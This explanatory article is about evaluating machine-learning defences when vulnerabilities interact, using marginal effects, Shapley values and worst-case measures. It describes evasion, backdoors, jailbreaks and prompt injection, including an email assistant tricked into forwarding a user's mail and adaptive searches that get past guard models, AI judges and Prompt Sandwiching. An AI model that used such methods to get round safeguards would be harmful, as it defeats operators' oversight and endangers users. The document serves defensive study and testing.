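# Measuring whether machine learning defences work when vulnerabilities interact

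## What are entangled vulnerabilities?

Vulnerabilities in a machine learning system are entangled when how easily one can be exploited depends on the state of another, or on a defence installed for another. A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A spam filter, for instance, learns from labelled mail, and a chatbot learns from a very large body of text. Such programs are open to several different kinds of attack, and researchers have mostly studied these attacks, and built defences against them, one at a time. When vulnerabilities are entangled, a defence can work well against the attack it was built for and still leave the whole system no safer than before, or less safe.

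### The main attacks on learned models

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions stop signs that a vision system mistook for speed limit signs. In the textbook version, the attacker has an image x with the correct label y, and looks for a change δ that maximises the error of the model f, ℓ(f(x + δ), y), while keeping the size of δ within a limit ε. The limit is there so that a person would still see a stop sign.

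Poisoning happens earlier, during training, when the attacker adds to the training data or changes some of it. For example, spammers can poison a spam filter that keeps learning from incoming mail, because they write some of that mail. A backdoor is a kind of poisoning in which the attacker plants examples that link a trigger, such as a small sticker in the corner of a picture, to a wrong label. The model then works normally except on pictures with the sticker, so ordinary testing is unlikely to find the backdoor.

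In membership inference, the attacker wants to know whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The attack doesn't require the model to make a mistake. It relies on the model responding a little differently to records from its training than to new ones, as models tend to do. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of how defences affect risks other than their own, points out that people would mind because the records may belong to users of a dating app or to people with a health condition.

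An attacker can steal a model by copying its file. Without access to the file, an attacker can send a large number of queries to a commercial service that runs the model and train an imitation on the answers.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, introduced two more kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt that gets around the restrictions on a model's answers, for instance to obtain instructions for building a weapon. Prompt injection exploits the mixing of trusted instructions with untrusted text. In an example from Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker gets a model inside an email program to forward some of the user's messages to the attacker's inbox. The user may have done nothing unusual, because the attacker can plant the instructions in a message or web page that the model reads on the user's behalf.

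### Threat models, success rates and the usual test

Whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it. *SoK*, an early survey of the field by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), starts from the principle that security is measured against the goals and capabilities of the adversary a system should withstand. A threat model states what this adversary wants, knows and can change, and what resources they can use, such as queries, computing time or hours of human effort.

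An attacker's knowledge alone makes a large difference to how strong they are. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the training data and the model's architecture, while a black-box attacker can do little more than send inputs and read the outputs. Papernot and colleagues give the example of a model that detects intruders on a computer network. An insider may have access to the model itself, and an eavesdropper only to the network traffic. The insider is strictly the stronger adversary, and a defence that stops the eavesdropper may do nothing against the insider.

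The usual score is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of targets, on which an attack achieves its goal. The two can differ widely. Suppose an attacker has 100 forbidden questions, tries 50 wordings of each, and finds one wording per question that works. The attack success rate is 2% by attempts and 100% by targets. Both figures are correct, but only the second shows the operator that the attacker now has every answer.

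Some risks need other scores. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, a software library for testing defences, use robust accuracy for evasion, for example, and for membership inference the share of true members that an attack finds while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. Attacks also differ in the access they require:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | A common score |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Control of inputs to the finished model | Accuracy on altered inputs |
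| Backdoor | Control of some training data and of later inputs | Share of inputs with the trigger that get the attacker's label |
| Membership inference | Queries to the finished model | Share of members found at a fixed rate of false alarms |
| Model theft by imitation | Queries to the finished model | Accuracy of the imitation |
| Jailbreak | Control of the prompt | Share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer |
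| Prompt injection | Control of text that the model reads | Share of cases in which the attacker's task gets done |

The scores in the table have no common unit, so it is hard to assess a defence that lowers one score and raises another. Jailbreaks are also hard to score. Rando, Zhang and colleagues note in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers commonly use another language model to judge the answers. Many such judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success for the attacker, even when it contains nothing harmful.

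In a standard defence evaluation, researchers choose a model and test cases, fix a threat model, run some known attacks with and without the defence, and report how much the defence reduced the attack success rate and ordinary accuracy. According to Rando and colleagues, all of this was well defined in the classic image experiments. The attacker wanted a misclassification and could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and researchers measured success by the model's accuracy on a test set. A stricter evaluation adds an adaptive attack, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defence.

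This procedure tests a defence only against the risk named in its own threat model. That narrow scope is useful for many purposes because it makes two defences against the same attack comparable. Waheed and colleagues reviewed eleven existing software libraries and judged that none of them let a user examine how a defence against one risk affects a different one. Vassilev and colleagues advise developers to evaluate properties such as accuracy and robustness together for every new defence. They concede that this takes more resources and makes the results harder to rank, since a new method may be better on one property and worse on another.

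### Four forms of entanglement

A defence against one risk can change a system's exposure to another that it wasn't designed to address. Duddu and colleagues call this an unintended interaction, and it can either increase or reduce the other risk. Their opening example is adversarial training, which counters evasion by including altered inputs in the training data but can also make membership inference easier. Defences can also interfere with each other. Owners sometimes watermark a model by training it to give prearranged answers to a few odd inputs, so that they can later recognise a stolen copy. Such a watermark can be a backdoor that the owner has planted, so a tool that removes backdoors may also remove this proof of ownership and leave the model more exposed to theft.

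Two attacks can also reinforce each other. An attacker who alters only the input must change it enough to fool an intact model, and a person may notice the change. An attacker who tampers only with the model risks disturbing its behaviour on other inputs, which may reveal the tampering. Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, studied attackers who do both, and use the term "mutual reinforcement" for how each kind of manipulation makes the other more effective. In a backdoor attack, the familiar case, the poisoned model misbehaves only when someone shows it the sticker, which has no effect on a clean model. A system may therefore pass separate tests against altered inputs and poisoned models but still fail when the two are combined.

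Vulnerabilities can also be entangled because an attacker can switch from one to another. Pang and colleagues describe altered inputs and poisoned models as different routes to one aim, the misclassification of a chosen input. If a carmaker hardens its vision system against altered stop signs, an attacker who wants a stop sign misread may try to poison the training data instead. This is the loosest of the four forms of entanglement, because the hardening leaves the training data no more exposed than before. But the hardening helps much less if the data are easy to poison than if poisoning them is difficult or impossible. The standard evaluation can't measure this difference because it restricts the attacker to one route.

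Finally, several defences can share a cause of failure. Chatbot operators often protect a model with a stack of defences, called layers. One layer may be the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Another may be a guard model, a separate classifier that blocks harmful requests or answers. If both layers learned from similar examples, a harmful request in a form unlike those examples may get past both.

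### Why learned models are prone to it

The idea that the parts of a learned system affect one another is older than most of this security research. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes the trouble engineers at Google had maintaining such systems, and sums up one source of it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". It gives the example of a model with several input signals. If the typical values of one signal change, the weight the model gives to each of the others may change too. Adding or removing a signal has similar effects, as does changing the learning settings, the sampling method or the selection of data. This happens because training adjusts the model's parameters jointly to fit the data as a whole, and does not set aside a group of parameters for each task the engineers have in mind.

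Sculley and colleagues were writing about maintenance rather than attacks, but their point also applies to security, because many defences make the kinds of changes they list. Adversarial training changes the training data, as does removing outliers, a common defence against poisoning. Differential privacy changes the learning procedure by adding noise during training, so that no single person's record has much influence on the result. All of these defences retrain the model, which can also affect risks other than the one the engineers meant to address.

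A guard model, by contrast, stands outside the main model and leaves its parameters unchanged. This removes some of the problem, but Sculley and colleagues describe a related difficulty with systems made of several models. When one model learns to correct the output of another, the correction depends on the errors the original model makes, and improving either part can make the whole system worse. Combinations of models that vote have a similar weakness. They often work well because their members make unrelated mistakes, so improving one member can lower the group's accuracy if its remaining mistakes coincide more closely with those of the others.

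Conventional software is easier to repair one fault at a time because programmers divide it into components with strict boundaries, and can often correct a bug in one component without touching the rest. For example, in SQL injection, a well-known attack on websites, the attacker types database commands into a form that expects something else, such as a name. A badly written program passes the commands to the database, which executes them. Programmers can fix this fault where it occurs by sending the commands and the user's data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command.

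David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection can't be fixed in the same way as SQL injection, although the two look alike. Developers put their own instructions and untrusted content into a single prompt and rely on a boundary between them, but current language models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" there. According to *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025), a summary of the warning by the trade association ADS Group, it may never be possible to mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

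Conventional programs have hidden dependencies too, so their contrast with learned models is one of degree. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. Designers can also restore some boundaries around a learned model, even if they cannot draw them inside it. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume prompt injection will sometimes succeed, and divide the work among several models with different permissions or let a model reach untrusted material only through a well-defined interface. Testing is needed to determine how far such measures disentangle a particular system.

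### Other names for the same thing

"Entangled" is not a settled term in this literature. Sculley and colleagues use "entanglement" for the mixing of signals within a model and do not discuss attacks. Waheed and colleagues distinguish intended interactions (between a defence and the risk it is meant to reduce), unintended interactions (between a defence and some other risk), and conflicts (when defences hinder each other). Vassilev and colleagues write about trade-offs between the attributes of a trustworthy system. Other papers use "interference" when one defence changes the performance of another, and "correlated failure" when several layers let the same attack through. These terms overlap but are not synonyms, so a search for any one of them will miss much of the relevant work.

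## What should "effectiveness" mean when vulnerabilities interact?

An effective defence lowers an attacker's chance of success, but by how much depends on the attacker and on which other defences are in place. These details matter more when a system has several interacting vulnerabilities than when it has only one, because the same defence can look like the most valuable part of the system under one definition of effectiveness and worthless under another. An evaluation therefore needs an estimand, the exact quantity its experiments are meant to estimate.

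Researchers often skip this step. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods on a Llama 2 chat model. Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 0.89, and an older method, GCG, had 0.31. But GCG was scored on a single answer to each harmful request, while Generation Exploitation was scored on the most promising of 392. If a request draws a harmful answer only 1% of the time, the chance of at least one in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 0.98. The two rates estimate different quantities, so the gap between them doesn't show which method is better.

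### One named attack

The simplest definition of effectiveness is the reduction in the success of one named attack. Let a(r, S) be the attack success rate by route r when the set of defences S is in place, counted as the share of targets on which the attack works. The usual test of a defence d then reports

a(r, ∅) − a(r, {d}),

where ∅ stands for no defences and r is the route that d should close.

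An invented example shows how this compares with the other definitions. Suppose attackers can reach the same goal by route A or route B. With no defences, route A succeeds on 80% of targets and route B on 60%. Defence 1 cuts route A's success rate to 10%, and defence 2 does the same for route B. Neither defence affects the other route.

| Defences in place (invented figures) | Route A | Route B | Attacker's better route | Reduction from 0.8 |
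|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Defence 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Defence 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

When each defence is tested on its own route, defence 1 scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and defence 2 scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Both figures are correct and reproducible. They show that each defence works as intended, but not how much safer it makes the system.

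Even as a measure of the mechanism, the figure holds only for the attack tested. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) placed a guard model in front of a small open chatbot, which cut the success rate of an automated search for working prompts from 0.74 to 0.03. A different attack, in which another language model rewrote its own prompts, got past the same guard model at a rate of 0.19 with a thirtieth of the search effort.

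### The attacker's best attack

A best-response attacker looks at the defences in place and then picks the route that works best against them. The success of such an attacker is

W(S) = max over r of a(r, S),

and the protection that a set of defences gives is the drop in this number, v(S) = W(∅) − W(S).

The last column of the table gives v(S) for the invented example. Defence 1 alone is worth 0.2 rather than 0.7, because the attacker switches to route B, which still works on 0.6 of targets. Defence 2 alone is worth 0, because it closes a route the attacker wasn't going to use. Together they are worth 0.7.

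*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that a defence's worst case should be judged against the strongest possible attacker. One defence it tests, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after any untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. Stock prompt injections from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against this defence, while a search adapted to it succeeded more than 95% of the time. Whether Prompt Sandwiching counts as effective therefore depends on whether effectiveness is defined by resistance to stock attacks or to the strongest attacker.

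It is debatable how strong the "strongest" attack should be. Nasr and colleagues allow the attacker a large amount of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break, which is sensible for judging an idea. An operator who expects attackers with few resources may also care how hard the defence is to break, and can include this in the definition by taking the maximum only over attacks that fit a stated budget. This gives a curve, with one value of W(S) for each budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences against evasion, recommends a curve of this kind for the size of the change an attacker may make to an image.

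### Marginal effect and interaction

Few operators start from an undefended system. The question for them is usually what one more defence would add, which is its marginal effect given the defences already there:

m(d | S) = W(S) − W(S ∪ {d}).

In the example, the marginal effect of defence 2 is 0 when nothing else is in place and 0.5 when defence 1 is. The marginal effect of defence 1 is 0.2 alone and 0.7 when defence 2 is already in place. A marginal effect is therefore meaningless without S, the set of defences already in place. It also depends on the model. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate control rooms, varies one defence at a time with the rest held fixed, and reports that even the sign of its guardrails' effect depends on the model behind the agents.

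The interaction of two defences is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects:

I(1, 2) = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) = 0.7 − 0.2 − 0 = 0.5.

The definition comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) describes the quantity as the added value of cooperation. It also equals the marginal effect of either defence when the other is present minus its marginal effect when the other is absent, which is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 for defence 1 and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for defence 2.

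Two defences interact positively when they need each other, as locks on the front and back doors do, and negatively when they partly do the same job. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, ran scripted attacks on simple stand-ins for chatbot services and counted the vulnerable behaviours. The undefended service had 40. A filter for suspicious phrases removed 15 of them, and limits on request rates, answer length and choice of model together removed 34. Those reductions add up to 49, but there were only 40 behaviours to remove, so the interaction between the filter and the limits must be −9 or lower. Much of the overlap came from jailbreaks and leaks of the system's hidden instructions, which each defence stopped on its own.

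Interaction in this sense can be large even when the defences don't interfere with each other. In the invented example, defence 1 holds route A at 0.1 with or without defence 2, and defence 2 holds route B at 0.1 with or without defence 1. The whole interaction of 0.5 comes from the attacker's freedom to choose between routes, so a test for interference alone would miss it. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024), for instance, compares each defence's performance in a combination with its performance alone. That is the right comparison for finding out whether two defences can coexist, and it would show no conflict between defences 1 and 2, but it doesn't measure how much the pair protects the system.

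The absence of a defence can also mean different things. When early layers pass only doubtful inputs to a later one, a tester who switches off the later layer has to decide whether the system blocks those inputs or lets them through. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, distinguish switching the layer off from keeping it in place with a constant answer, which isolates the influence of its answers. In their gateway against prompt injection, the layer's apparent contribution ranged from 12 to 674 changed decisions out of 25,000, depending only on how they switched it off. A report of a marginal effect should therefore state what the system does when the defence is absent.

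### Averaging over every order: the Shapley value

The marginal effect of a defence depends on which defences are already in place, so the credit it gets depends on the order of installation, and no order is more correct than another. If defence 1 is installed first, it accounts for 0.2 of the total protection and defence 2 for 0.5. If defence 2 is installed first, it accounts for 0 and defence 1 for 0.7.

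The Shapley value settles the matter by averaging over all orders. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s for dividing the winnings of a group among its members. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines it by lining the players up at random, with every order equally likely, and taking the expected amount that a player adds to those ahead in the line. For a defence d, with P the set of defences ahead of it,

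φ(d) = E[v(P ∪ {d}) − v(P)].

Two defences can be applied in only two orders, so φ(1) = (0.2 + 0.7)/2 = 0.45 and φ(2) = (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25. These values add up to 0.7, the protection the pair gives. The scores from the separate tests, 0.7 and 0.5, add up to 1.2, but a success rate cannot fall by more than 1.

Shapley showed that this is the only way to divide the total that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the whole, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and each player's share of two games combined is the sum of their shares in each. One of Shapley's examples has the same structure as the two routes. Some players own a left glove and others a right glove, a pair sells for a dollar, and a single glove is worth nothing. With one glove of each kind, each owner's value is 50 cents. If a second left-glove owner joins, the right-glove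 owner's value rises to about 67 cents and each left-glove owner's value falls to about 17 cents. Similarly, if an operator adds an exact copy of defence 2 to the invented system, the value of the original falls from 0.25 to about 0.08, although it works as well as before.

A defence with a low Shapley value may therefore be redundant rather than weak. The method can also treat attacks as the players. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) does this to estimate how much each attack contributes when developers use a collection of attacks to make a model safer.

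The Shapley value has two practical drawbacks. First, it needs v(S) for every combination of defences. For the seven safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed studied, that would mean testing 128 systems, each with its own search for the best attack. Second, v(S) must be a single number, and Shapley warned that this assumes all players measure their gains on the same scale. Scores for different risks have no common unit, so dividing credit across them requires first deciding how bad each risk is relative to the others.

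### When a defence makes another route easier

So far, neither defence in the invented example has done any harm. But if defence 1 also raised the success of route B from 0.6 to 0.9, its own test, on route A, would still show a gain of 0.7. The best-response attacker's success would rise from 0.8 on the undefended system to 0.9 on the defended one, so the defence would pass its evaluation while making the system less safe.

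Defence 1 may still be worth having. Suppose that defence 2 brings route B down to 0.1 even when defence 1 is present, which someone would have to check. The pair then gives the same protection of 0.7 as before. Defence 1 is worth −0.1 alone and 0.7 after defence 2, so its Shapley value is 0.3. Defence 2 is worth 0 alone and 0.8 after defence 1, so its Shapley value is 0.4. The interaction has grown from 0.5 to 0.8, and defence 2 now has the higher Shapley value, although its performance alone has not changed.

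An operator who saw only the Shapley value of 0.3 might install defence 1 by itself and end up worse off. An average over installation orders can be positive even when the first step is harmful, so it is a poor guide to installing defences one by one.

### Attackers who can try both routes

The best-response attacker in these calculations picks one route and uses it on every target. Many real attackers can try route A and, if it fails, try route B on the same target. How often they succeed depends on whether the two routes work on the same targets, which can't be worked out from each route's separate success rate.

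In the original example with no defences, route A works on 80 of 100 targets and route B works on 60. If all 60 are among the 80, the attacker succeeds on 80. If route B works on all 20 targets where route A fails, the attacker succeeds on all 100. The joint success rate can therefore be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.0. It would be 0.92 if the routes were statistically independent, but there is rarely a good reason to assume this. With both defences in place, the same reasoning gives a range from 0.1 to 0.2.

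This can change how we judge a defence. Defence 2 alone did not lower the success rate of an attacker who must commit to one route. But if the undefended joint rate is 1.0, 20 of the targets are open only to route B. Defence 2 reduces route B to 10 targets, which leaves a joint rate between 0.8 and 0.9, a reduction of 0.1 to 0.2.

The two measures differ in whether the maximum is taken before or after averaging. Let s(r, x) be 1 if route r works on target x, and 0 if it doesn't. An attacker who must choose a single route for all targets can achieve a success rate of max over r of mean over x of s(r, x). An attacker who can try every route on each target achieves mean over x of max over r of s(r, x), which is always at least as high. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the second quantity, though they note that the single worst attack often comes very close to it. They were drawing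 on experience with image classifiers, where many attacks are variations on one method and so tend to succeed on the same images. Routes as different as poisoning and evasion may overlap much less.

Layered defences raise the same difficulty, except that the attacker must get past every layer. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), two AI judges each missed 10.5% of harmful actions, and both missed the same 5.2%. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed only 1.1%. In both cases, evaluators have to record results for each target, because the overlap can't be calculated from the averages.

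### Which quantity for whom?

Carlini and colleagues point out that the purpose of an evaluation should determine its method. They contrast a spam filter facing outsiders who can't see the model with a self-driving car's vision system, where the worst case is what counts. The purpose should also determine the choice of estimand.

A researcher with a new defence mostly wants to know whether the idea works. The reduction in attack success on the defence's own route is a reasonable measure of this, provided that the attack is the strongest available on that route and the researcher limits the claim to that route. Carlini and colleagues apply the same limit to critics. They argue that an attack from outside the stated threat model may show that a defence has little practical use, but it doesn't refute a claim the designers never made. For researchers who compare defences for use in many different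 systems, marginal effects in several typical stacks are more useful, or Shapley values if they are feasible to compute.

A deployer, meaning an organisation that runs the system, has to decide which defences to add to its particular stack. For that it needs to know each defence's marginal effect given that stack, against attackers who are free to change routes. In the invented example, a deployer who can add only one defence should choose defence 1, and one who already has defence 1 gains a further 0.5 from defence 2. Neither decision requires the Shapley value. The deployer also has to measure the effect on its own system, since Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the strength of a safeguard depends on the stack, the adversary and the model together. It then has to weigh the gain against any loss of ordinary usefulness. Carlini and colleagues accept that even a small loss of accuracy may be too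 much where attacks are improbable and errors do little harm.

Regulators have more reason to look at the level W(S) than at any reduction. Suppose one company's model starts at 0.8 and another's at 0.3, and defences bring both down to 0.1. The reductions are 0.7 and 0.2, but the public is equally exposed to both models. A rule that rewarded reductions would favour the company with the worse starting point. If the regulator is worried about attackers who can try several routes on each target, the level should be the joint rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed call the equivalent for a stack of safeguards the "assembled-stack residual" and measure it by attacking the whole pipeline at once.

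### Nobody observes the best attack

One objection applies to every definition that uses W(S): no one can run the best attack, because no one knows what it is. A tester can still run a named attack and report the result. Carlini and colleagues concede that the worst case is usually impossible to compute exactly. A few hundred random samples are enough to estimate a model's average error, but there is no such shortcut for its worst-case error.

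Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide the gap between measured and true risk into three parts for attacks on image classifiers. Testers search only a limited set of altered images, though a real attacker may use any that a person wouldn't notice. They maximise a convenient stand-in for the model's error instead of the error itself. Their search may also stop before it finds the maximum. Each of these can make the measured risk lower than the true risk, but not higher.

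That one-sidedness also answers the objection. If any attack succeeds on a share p of targets, the best attack succeeds on at least p, so every attack gives a lower bound on W(S). The 1% that stock attacks achieved against Prompt Sandwiching was a valid but very low bound, and the adapted search raised it to 95%. Testing can therefore show that a system is unsafe, but not that it is safe. An upper bound requires a certificate, a mathematical proof that no attack in a stated class can do better.

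The measured attack success rate is a lower bound only if the successes it counts are real. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which attacks succeed 50% of the time and an automated judge classifies 80% of answers correctly. The expected measured rate can be 46% or 60%, depending on which kind of mistake the judge tends to make, so it can overstate the true rate. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason. A rate measured on a few dozen targets may also be too high by chance.

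A more awkward problem is that the bound applies to W(S) but not to differences between its values. Protection, marginal effects, interactions and Shapley values are all calculated from such differences, so weak attacks can make a defence look better or worse than it is. In the invented example, a tester who knows only route A would measure a drop from 0.8 to 0.1 and credit defence 1 with 0.7, when the true drop is 0.2. A tester who knows only route B would measure 0.6 before and after, and credit the defence with nothing.

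Unequal attack effort can also distort the comparison. Alotaibi and Ahmed started each attack on a defended model from the prompts that had worked on the undefended one, then searched further. With one safeguard, an added instruction that encourages refusals, the attack success rate was 0.75, compared with 0.74 with no defence. They don't conclude that the safeguard did harm, because the attacks on the defended model had involved more searching. The undefended model's rate might also have risen with the same extra search.

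## What goes wrong when a defence is tested against one attack at a time?

Testing a defence against a single attack shows only how often that attack gets past it. Other attacks may succeed on different inputs, and two attacks used together may succeed where neither does alone. Testers who run several attacks must combine the results, and different ways of combining them can lead to opposite conclusions about the same defence.

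### Three summaries of the same results

Suppose a tester runs three attacks on five inputs, and the model has a defence against attack A.

| Input (invented results) | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | succeeds | fails | fails | succeeds |
| 2 | fails | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| 3 | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| 4 | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
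| 5 | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Success rate | 20% | 40% | 40% | 80% |

A tester who reports only attack A gives a success rate of 20%. The average over the three attacks is 33%. The worst case per input, which the previous section used for an attacker who can try every attack on each input, is 80%.

Researchers often call the worst case the "union", because the attacker may choose from the union of several sets of changes. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, use the average to study trade-offs between kinds of change, but consider the worst case more natural for security. The average describes an attacker who picks an attack without looking at the input, which few attackers have a reason to do.

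The average also depends on which attacks the tester includes. If the tester adds a fourth attack that never works, the average in the example falls from 33% to 25%, though the model is no safer. The worst case stays at 80%, because adding an attack can raise it but never lower it.

As the previous section showed for two routes, the separate success rates don't determine the worst case, which also depends on whether the attacks work on the same inputs.

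Published scores can be hard to compare because authors use the same names for different measures. *Generalist++* (2025) defines its "union" score as the average of a model's accuracy under two kinds of attack. As *S2O* (2026) points out, union accuracy in the usual sense can't exceed the lowest of the separate accuracies. A model with 60% accuracy under one attack and 40% under another would score 50% by the *Generalist++* definition and at most 40% by the usual one.

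### Protection against one kind of change

Most of the evidence on this problem comes from image classifiers. Researchers group small changes to an image by how the size of the change is limited. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to any single pixel value, an ℓ1 limit the total change across all pixel values, an ℓ2 limit the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and an ℓ0 limit the number of pixels that change. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit can alter the whole image faintly, while one with an ℓ1 limit can alter a few pixels a lot.

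Tramèr and Boneh trained classifiers to resist one or two kinds of change and tested them on 1,000 images from CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. One of their attacks rotated each image by up to 30 degrees and shifted it by up to three pixels. The table shows the share of images that each classifier still classified correctly.

| Attacks in the test | Attacks in training | Average accuracy | Worst case per image |
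|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | ℓ∞ only | 44.9% | 16.4% |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | ℓ1 only | 60.0% | 53.1% |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | Both | 64.1% | 61.1% |
| ℓ∞ and rotation | ℓ∞ only | 40.0% | 8.7% |
| ℓ∞ and rotation | Rotation only | 41.3% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ and rotation | Both | 72.4% | 65.7% |

The model trained on ℓ∞ changes was right 71.0% of the time against those changes alone, but only 8.7% of the time when the attacker could also rotate the image. Testing it only against ℓ∞ changes would have missed this drop. Averaging accuracy across the attacks can also hide this kind of failure. The model trained only on rotations averaged 41.3%, but it classified no image correctly under both attacks.

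Training on both kinds of change helped a great deal, but the best model trained this way reached only 61.1% accuracy in the worst case. Separate models reached 71.0% against ℓ∞ changes and 66.2% against ℓ1 changes, so a single model that matched both could have reached 66.2% in the worst case.

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that in a simple artificial setting no model can resist both kinds of change. Each input has a label, +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals the label, and a large number of weak features each lean very slightly towards it, with a mean of +η or −η. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 2 can flip the strong feature. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 2η can't flip it, but can shift every weak feature to lean the other way.

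When the ℓ1 attacker flips the strong feature of an input labelled +1, that feature usually points to −1 while the weak features lean towards +1. When the ℓ∞ attacker shifts the weak features of an input labelled −1, the altered input has exactly the same distribution. The model cannot tell the two cases apart, so any answer it gives is wrong for one of them. The same argument works with the labels reversed. The error rates against the two attackers therefore add up to at least 1, so their average is at least 1/2, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh proved a nearly identical result for ℓ∞ changes and rotations.

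The proof explains how a conflict can arise, but not how severe it is for real images. Tramèr and Boneh stress that their artificial data are much simpler than real data. On photographs, they measured a loss of around five percentage points, whereas the conflict in the theorem is complete.

### Wider tests of image classifiers

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) later extended these tests to 180 attacks, running 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The attacks included colour shifts and small distortions of shape as well as the usual pixel changes. Dai and colleagues scored a model on each attack by taking its accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a model trained specifically against that attack. The best average score was 67.76%. On its worst attack, every model did worse than random guessing, and the best score was only 3.30%.

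The worst score here is a model's score against its single worst attack. Choosing the worst attack separately for each image would give a score at least as bad. The worst score is also sensitive to the list of attacks, since one very strong attack out of 180 can determine it. The three best models by worst score ranked only fourth to sixth by average score. When Dai and colleagues trained a model for longer, its average score generally rose, which on its own would have encouraged a developer to keep training, but its worst score fell. They traced the fall to a single type of attack, elastic distortion.

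Newer models are better, but the pattern remains. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues tested 30 defended models under all four pixel limits, using 1,000 images for each model and limit. For each image, they recorded the smallest successful change found by any attack in their collection, which gives the worst case for that image at every attack strength. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under the ℓ∞ limit was in the bottom half under each of the other three. At standard attack strengths, its accuracy was 66.7% under the ℓ∞ limit and 7.8% under the ℓ1 limit.

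Training against several kinds of change didn't guarantee a good rank under all of them. One of the 20 CIFAR-10 models came from *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), an early attempt to train against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together. It ranked near the top under the ℓ0 and ℓ1 limits but 15th under the ℓ∞ limit. But on the larger ImageNet photographs, three of the ten models ranked near the top under all four limits, so a model that is good against one kind of change can also be good against the others.

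The strength of an attack matters as well as the kind of change it makes. Benchmarks usually fix one strength, but when Scionis and colleagues varied it under the ℓ2 limit, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in a ranking based on a standard set of attacks. A defence can therefore rank first just because its developers chose the same strength that the benchmark uses.

Developers have made only modest progress on the worst case. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several specialised networks and chooses among them for each image. On CIFAR-100, its worst-case accuracy across ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes was 18.23%, up from 15.86% for the better of two earlier methods. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the figure rose from 37.52% to 39.65%. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review, ranks robustness to the worst of many attacks first among the field's open problems.

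### Collections of jailbreaks

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reviews several comparisons of chatbot defences, the largest of which tested nine defences against 19 attacks, and reports that none of them found a defence that was best against every attack. An operator who chose a defence by its score on one jailbreak might therefore have chosen a different defence after testing with another jailbreak.

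The choice of summary matters even more for jailbreaks than for attacks on image classifiers. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested a suite of jailbreaks on models that accept both pictures and text, with guard models in front of them. When the guard model was the only defence, the best single attack broke between 53% and 73% of the requests that at least one attack in the suite broke. Carlini and colleagues found that the single worst attack on image classifiers often comes close to the worst case per input, but that evidently doesn't hold for this suite.

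The average success rate per attack was much further off. The whole suite's success rate was 3.3 times that average on undefended models and 6.8 times in the best-defended case. The gap widens because a defence can stop most attacks but leave one that still works. If nine out of ten attacks drop to zero and the tenth still succeeds on 60% of requests, the average is 6%, but an attacker who tries all ten succeeds on 60%.

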